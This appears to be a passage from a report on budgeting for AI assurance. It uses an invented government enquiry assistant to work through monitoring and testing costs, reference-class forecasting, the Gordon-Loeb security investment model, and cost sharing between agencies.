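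Falling prices could make today's budgets more generous than they look. IDC cites data showing that the average price of tokens fell by about half in a year, but companies used more tokens, so their bills did not fall. If computing became 50% cheaper and use stayed the same, testing and monitoring the enquiry assistant would cost $33,000 a year less. That is a saving of only 9%, because most of the money pays for people. The saving would be much larger if cheap models became reliable enough to take over some of the reviewers' work.

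Extra spending may also add little control. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by DNSFilter, which filters internet traffic for businesses. Cybersecurity budgets had grown at 74.5% of the respondents' organisations, and AI security and governance was the most common choice for the next dollar. Yet 61.8% could not say that all their security tools were actively monitored. These data do not fully support the headline, because the survey did not measure whether control had fallen and most of the budget growth it recorded was not specifically for AI governance. WitnessAI similarly describes controls that "slow deployment without reducing risk", though it sells an alternative.

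A more basic problem is that some organisations may not know which AI systems they have. Only 0.5% of the people DNSFilter surveyed thought their employees used more than ten AI tools, but 15.2% of the organisations whose network traffic it measured connected to more than ten AI vendors. The two groups are not the same, and connecting to a vendor doesn't prove regular use. But a company that doesn't know which AI systems it has could spend heavily on assurance and miss the ones that need it most.

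Underspending is therefore likely in some settings but unproven as a general rule. It is most likely where outsiders bear the harm and errors take months to discover, as with the enquiry assistant. It is less likely at a bank that would lose its own money if its lending model failed. An organisation with many similar services could test whether it underspends by choosing half of them at random for extra review and comparing the harm in the two groups. It would have to measure harm the same way in both, for example through equal random samples of conversations, because the services with extra review would otherwise appear to have more problems.

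## How can a lifecycle assurance budget be built, and how much is enough?

An organisation can estimate the cost of each assurance activity, add up the costs and check how much the total depends on its assumptions. Whether the total is enough depends on how much harm the money prevents. The enquiry assistant's yearly costs, all invented, add up as follows.

| Activity | Yearly cost (invented) | Share |
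|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $246,000 | 29% |
| Incidents | $220,000 | 26% |
| Testing | $126,000 | 15% |
| Updates | $120,000 | 14% |
| Compliance | $75,000 | 9% |
| Red-teaming | $60,000 | 7% |
| Total | $847,000 | 100% |

Compliance also costs $250,000 to set up, which brings the five-year cost of assurance to $4,485,000. Building and serving the assistant cost $4,500,000, so assurance is about half of the total. Each conversation costs about seven cents to assure and five cents to serve. Including withdrawal ($100,000) and cost tracking ($20,000 a year) would raise assurance's share to 51%, but the calculations below leave them out.

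Labour makes up about $661,000 of the yearly total, or 78%. Expected losses and compensation add $120,000, and computing only $66,000.

### How the share changes

The result of one half depends heavily on the flag rate and the amount of traffic.

| Case (invented) | Assurance, five years | Build and serving | Assurance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | $4,485,000 | $4,500,000 | 50% |
| Flag rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5% | $3,765,000 | $4,500,000 | 46% |
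| Ten times the traffic | $13,935,000 | $31,500,000 | 31% |
| Both changes | $6,735,000 | $31,500,000 | 18% |

In this table, only the classifier and the review of flagged conversations grow with traffic. Holding incident costs constant understates them, because a wrong deadline would reach more people in a busier service. If everything in the incident line except readiness also grew tenfold, the last two shares would be 40% and 31%.

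A lower share isn't necessarily better. The agency could reach a flag rate of 0.1% by raising the classifier's threshold, which would save $144,000 a year in reviews. But the classifier would then miss 30 more harmful conversations a month, which at $1,000 each would add $360,000 of harm a year. A more accurate classifier could produce the same share without the added harm.

No single percentage therefore transfers from one system to another, even when both run the same software.

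### Percentage rules

*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (Huwyler, 2025) recommends setting aside 15% to 25% of the initial development cost each year for model maintenance, a figure it credits to Gartner. For the enquiry assistant, that would be $225,000 to $375,000 a year, less than half of the $847,000.

The rule may still be reasonable for maintenance alone, since the assistant's testing and updates together cost $246,000 a year, or 16% of the build cost. Using the rule to set the whole assurance budget would leave little or nothing for monitoring and incidents.

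Build cost is also a poor basis for the calculation because it doesn't change with use. At ten times the traffic, assurance would cost $2,737,000 a year, but the rule would still allow at most $375,000. The rule would also give less maintenance money to an agency that saved on the build by taking shortcuts, even though it would probably need more.

### What published cost models include

In published models, people also tend to cost more than computing, largely because of the models' assumptions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) attributes 60% of the €450,222 yearly cost of running AI agents to human governance and 7% to computing, but every input is assumed, from the number of faults per component to the price of tokens.

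Supervising the agents costs €337,808, which Goujon deducts from the savings instead of including in the running cost. Including it would raise the running cost to about €788,000, with people accounting for 77% and computing for less than 4%.

The model's results also depend heavily on supervision. Savings are 2.78 times the running cost in the central scenario, 4.74 times in the optimistic one and 0.86 times in the conservative one, where the agents cost more than they save. The central ratio falls to 1.54 if only supervision and errors are set to their conservative figure, and to 2.42 if only computing is.

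*ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software work by agents, gives two worked examples. The language model accounts for about 5.5% of the cost of a simple task with standard human oversight, and 23.2% for a complex task with minimal oversight. *ACEM* is inconsistent about whether these are percentages of the total cost or of the oversight cost, but either way the language model's share is larger when agents do more and people check less.

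Other models leave out costs that would matter for the enquiry assistant. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) considers staff who use a language model in their own work. As a share of the time the task takes by hand, the expected time is:

Speed ratio + (1 − accuracy)

The speed ratio is the time spent prompting the model and checking its answer, divided by the time the task takes by hand. If the answer is wrong, staff must also do the whole task by hand. With a speed ratio of 0.3 and an accuracy of 90%, a one-hour task therefore takes 0.4 hours on average. This calculation assumes that staff notice every wrong answer, so it can't be used for an assistant whose errors go straight to the public.

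*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a "total cost of agent ownership" with terms for interactions, evaluations, record-keeping and old versions that are still running, but none for labour. The printed formula also adds the evaluation cost *per interaction* to the monthly cost of all interactions. The enquiry assistant's five evaluations a month cost $3,000, but the formula would add only 0.3 cents to its monthly serving cost of $50,000.

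The lifecycle formula from Liu and colleagues avoids both problems because it has a term for labour and counts every cost over the same period. An organisation still has to supply its own figures.

### Starting from finished projects

The usual way to get realistic figures is to look at what similar projects actually cost, a method known as reference-class forecasting. Planners collect finished projects of the same kind, divide each one's actual cost by its estimate, and put the ratios in order. Suppose ten public enquiry services had these ratios for assurance:

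0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6, 4.0

An agency that wants enough money in eight cases out of ten would multiply its estimate by 1.3, which raises $4,485,000 to about $5.8 million. A ministry paying for all ten services should use the average, 1.4, because it would have to cover the service that cost four times its estimate. The median, 1.05, does not reflect most of the risk, as is also true of IT projects in general.

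The method accounts for costs that planners habitually forget, because the actual figures already include them. It is harder to use for AI assurance because records are lacking. Agencies without records could start by sharing the hours they spend on each activity. Hours are more useful than dollar totals because a reviewer's reading speed probably changes far more slowly than the price of computing.

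### Ranges and contingency

A budget with a single total also hides how far the actual cost could differ from it. The $4,485,000 is an average that includes $500,000 for large losses, which the agency will never pay in that form. With a 5% yearly chance of a $2,000,000 loss, and every other figure correct, the possible totals are:

| Large losses in five years | Probability | Assurance cost (invented) |
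|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | $3,985,000 |
| One | 20% | $5,985,000 |
| Two or more | 2% | $7,985,000 or more |

Contingency is money set aside for costs that may not arise. The agency would need $2,000,000 on top of the $3,985,000 to cover one large loss, and this would be enough in about 98% of cases.

Other inputs are uncertain too. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that reviews take ten minutes instead of 3.6, which would add $1,920,000 over five years. A budget of $4,485,000 would then be enough in only 58% of cases, while a budget of $5,985,000 would be enough in 93%.

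Two uncertain inputs can be combined by hand, but a real budget has dozens. Huwyler recommends Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every input from its likely range, adds up the budget, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of totals below a given sum is the chance that the sum will be enough. The results are only as good as the ranges, and inputs that tend to go wrong together need to vary together in the simulation. For example, a bad model update could produce more flags, slower reviews and an incident in the same month.

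Huwyler also suggests a reserve of 10% to 15% of the operating budget for problems that nobody has modelled. For the assistant, whose serving and assurance cost $1,447,000 a year, the reserve would be $145,000 to $217,000 a year. Even five years of reserves at the higher rate would cover only about half of one large loss, so a percentage can't replace the calculation.

Before running a simulation, planners can change one input at a time to see which matter most. Abate, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-benefit analysis of an AI-driven operational digital platform for integrated electric mobility*, use this kind of ranking along with scenarios and simulation. They also note that ordinary cost-benefit analyses rarely list the cost of retraining models separately. A ranking for the enquiry assistant might look like this:

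| Change in one assumption (invented) | Change in yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Each review takes 10 minutes, not 3.6 | +$384,000 |
| The yearly chance of a large loss is 10%, not 5% | +$100,000 |
| The law does not treat the assistant as high-risk | −$75,000, and no set-up cost |
| Each test run costs $0.44, not $0.15 | +$69,600 |
| The agency needs a fourth update each year | +$40,000 |
| The classifier is free | −$30,000 |

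The agency should time a few hundred reviews before it spends a week negotiating the price of the classifier.

### Spending until the last dollar prevents a dollar of loss

A careful estimate shows what a chosen set of activities will cost, but the agency could always test or review more. The standard economic answer is to keep spending as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

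*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates the rule with an invented manufacturer. A breach of one of its data sets would cost $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. Spending *z* million dollars cuts the chance to 20% / (1 + *z*). The first million therefore prevents $10 million of expected loss, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million, so the firm should stop at $4 million.

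Another set of data is worth the same but has an 80% chance of a breach. The example assumes that spending reduces the risk faster for this data, so the first million prevents $70 million of expected loss and the fourth only about $600,000. Because the fourth million would cost more than it saves, the firm should stop at $3 million, less than it spends on the safer data. A system with a higher risk doesn't always need more money, because the right amount depends on how much loss the next dollar prevents.

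The same rule led to the enquiry assistant's 5,000 flags a month, assuming that finding a case prevents $1,000 of harm. The agency may be unable to measure that figure, but it can ask whether a missed case does more than $3,000 of harm, which is what each additional case would cost to find at 20,000 flags a month. Managers who know what happens when someone misses a payment can probably answer that, even if they can't name an exact figure.

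Break-even figures are also useful when an improvement has an upfront cost. Liu and colleagues compare two designs by adding the difference in set-up cost to each later year's differences in running cost and in the value of the work, discounted to today's money. Suppose the agency spends $200,000 developing and validating the model judge that could screen its flags. The judge then saves about $138,000 a year but discards four real cases a month. Missing those cases causes $48,000 of harm a year, so the net gain is about $90,000 a year. At a discount rate of 4%, five years of this gain are worth $399,000, or $199,000 after the set-up cost. The judge would stop being worthwhile if it discarded about eight real cases a month.

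### The 37% result

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked whether there is a general limit to worthwhile spending on security. In their model, *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds without new protection, and *L* is the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance of an attack. The expected loss is therefore *v* × *L*. After a firm spends *z*, the chance of success falls to *S*, and the net benefit is:

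(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

Each additional dollar reduces *S* by less than the one before. Gordon and Loeb examined two families of curves with this property and found that the best amount to spend was always below about 37% of the expected loss (1/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718).

The limit is often lower. In the simplest case, *S* = *v* / (1 + *αz*), where *α* measures how well the spending works. The best amount to spend is (√*x* − 1) / *α*, where *x* = *α* × *v* × *L*. As a share of the expected loss, this is (√*x* − 1) / *x*, which is never more than 25%. If the expected loss is $400,000 and *α* is 0.00001, then *x* is 4 and the firm should spend $100,000. This halves the expected loss, and trying to remove the rest would cost more than it saved.

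The 37% is a ceiling and not a target, so a firm that spends 30% may still be spending too much. It also holds only under several conditions:

- The firm already has basic protection, and the new spending brings no new fixed costs.
- The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000.
- There is one threat and one period, so nothing changes over time.
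- The loss is not catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for protecting national or public assets.

Fixed costs raise the limit directly. If the expected loss is $1,200,000 and the new protection requires a half-time post costing $90,000, the share of that loss worth spending can rise by 7.5 percentage points. Because of the last condition, the result doesn't help determine how much a frontier developer should spend to prevent a catastrophe.

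The ceiling can still serve as a rough check on the assistant's monitoring. A hundred harmful conversations a month at $1,000 each make an expected loss of $1,200,000 a year, so the ceiling, about 37% of that, is $441,000. Monitoring costs $246,000, or 21% of the expected loss. The agency shouldn't compare its $847,000 total with the ceiling, because the other activities address other losses and $120,000 of the total is expected loss and compensation.

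### Where the limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was a limit for every curve with diminishing returns. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it is not. Willemson's curves describe a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount *b*:

*S* = *v* × (1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*

The highest share worth spending is ((*k* − 1) / *k*)^(*k* − 1), which is 44% when *k* is 3 and approaches 50% as *k* falls towards 2. Willemson then adjusted the curves to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, and the share still came close to 50%. Dropping one smoothness requirement allows *k* to approach 1, and the share then approaches 100%. With *k* near 1, each dollar reduces the threat almost as much as the one before until the threat is gone, so the firm has little reason to stop halfway.

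Some AI faults resemble this case. If the agency checks the fees the assistant quotes against an official table, each fee added to the check removes about as much risk as the one before, assuming people ask about all the fees equally often. But red-teaming for unknown faults probably has steeply diminishing returns, as in Gordon and Loeb's curves.

Willemson also cites earlier counterexamples by Kjell Hausken, who used curves on which the first dollars spent achieve little. An agency may see this pattern when it starts monitoring, because a classifier without reviewers finds problems that nobody fixes. *Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the 37% rule can fail but notes that mathematicians have proved it for a much larger set of curves than the original two.

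The right amount to spend can be higher still when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and gains. A defender may then do best by spending up to the full potential loss, because enough protection can deter the attacker. A small change in vulnerability can move the best amount from nothing to the full potential loss. For the enquiry assistant, this applies to attempts to extract personal data but not to errors such as an outdated fee, which don't adapt to the monitor.

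*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the original model to attacks that come in groups, and likewise counts only spending beyond a firm's existing protection.

### When outsiders bear the loss

Organisations have less reason to pay for assurance when outsiders bear the harm. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents with access to many systems, because a breach can also harm customers, business partners and public infrastructure.

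If the agency compensates people for only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss from harmful conversations is $240,000 a year instead of $1,200,000, and the ceiling of 37% of expected loss drops to $88,000. Managers who applied the rule to the agency's accounts would conclude that $246,000 for monitoring was far too much, but that amount is well below the ceiling when the harm to the public is counted.

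The best amount to spend doesn't rise in proportion to the harm. In Gordon and Loeb's simplest case, an expected loss of $400,000 justified spending $100,000. If including harm to outsiders makes the expected loss five times as large, the best amount is about $347,000, or roughly 3.5 times as much.

Companies that sell AI in a market are an exception. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that counting harm to consumers does not always raise the best level of safety spending. More safety reduces the harm per unit sold, but it can also lower a company's accident costs and lead it to sell more, which creates more occasions for accidents. Which effect is larger depends on how accident costs respond to safety spending. A public agency has less reason to worry about this, because the number of people with questions about permits depends little on how well it monitors its assistant.

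### Sharing tests and reviewers

An agency can also get more assurance for the same money by sharing work with other agencies. Suppose ten agencies use the same vendor's model for similar assistants. They could share half of their test scenarios and red-team work, such as checks on privacy, abusive messages and questions in other languages. They also set up a joint review team and pay for one coordinator.

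| Yearly cost for each agency (invented) | Alone | Shared by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of tests | $90,000 | $49,500 |
| Red-team experts | $40,000 | $22,000 |
| Reviewers | $270,000 | $216,000 |
| Coordinator | None | $18,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $305,500 |

A joint team saves on reviewers by using their time fully. If each agency hired three reviewers for the work of 2.4, ten agencies would employ 30 people to do the work of 24. The joint team's 43,200 hours a year would also be enough to keep almost five people on duty day and night.

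Altogether, each agency saves $94,500 a year, about a tenth of what it spends on assurance with three reviewers. The saving isn't larger because someone still has to read every flagged conversation, whichever agency employs the reader.

Sharing can also make the tests better. If ten agencies split the $62,500 cost of expanding the test set from 500 to 3,000 scenarios, each would pay $6,250, but the extra scenarios would cover only the questions they have in common. The US General Services Administration already runs one set of tests on models that many federal agencies use, but each agency still has to test how a model behaves with its own documents.

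When agencies share tests, a fault that the tests miss will go unnoticed in ten services at once, and a vendor that learns the questions could train its model to pass them. The agencies should therefore each keep some scenarios of their own and regularly replace part of the common set. They also need a legal basis for letting a joint team read the public's conversations. If the law doesn't allow that, they can still share test scenarios, descriptions of faults and records of hours, none of which need to contain personal data.
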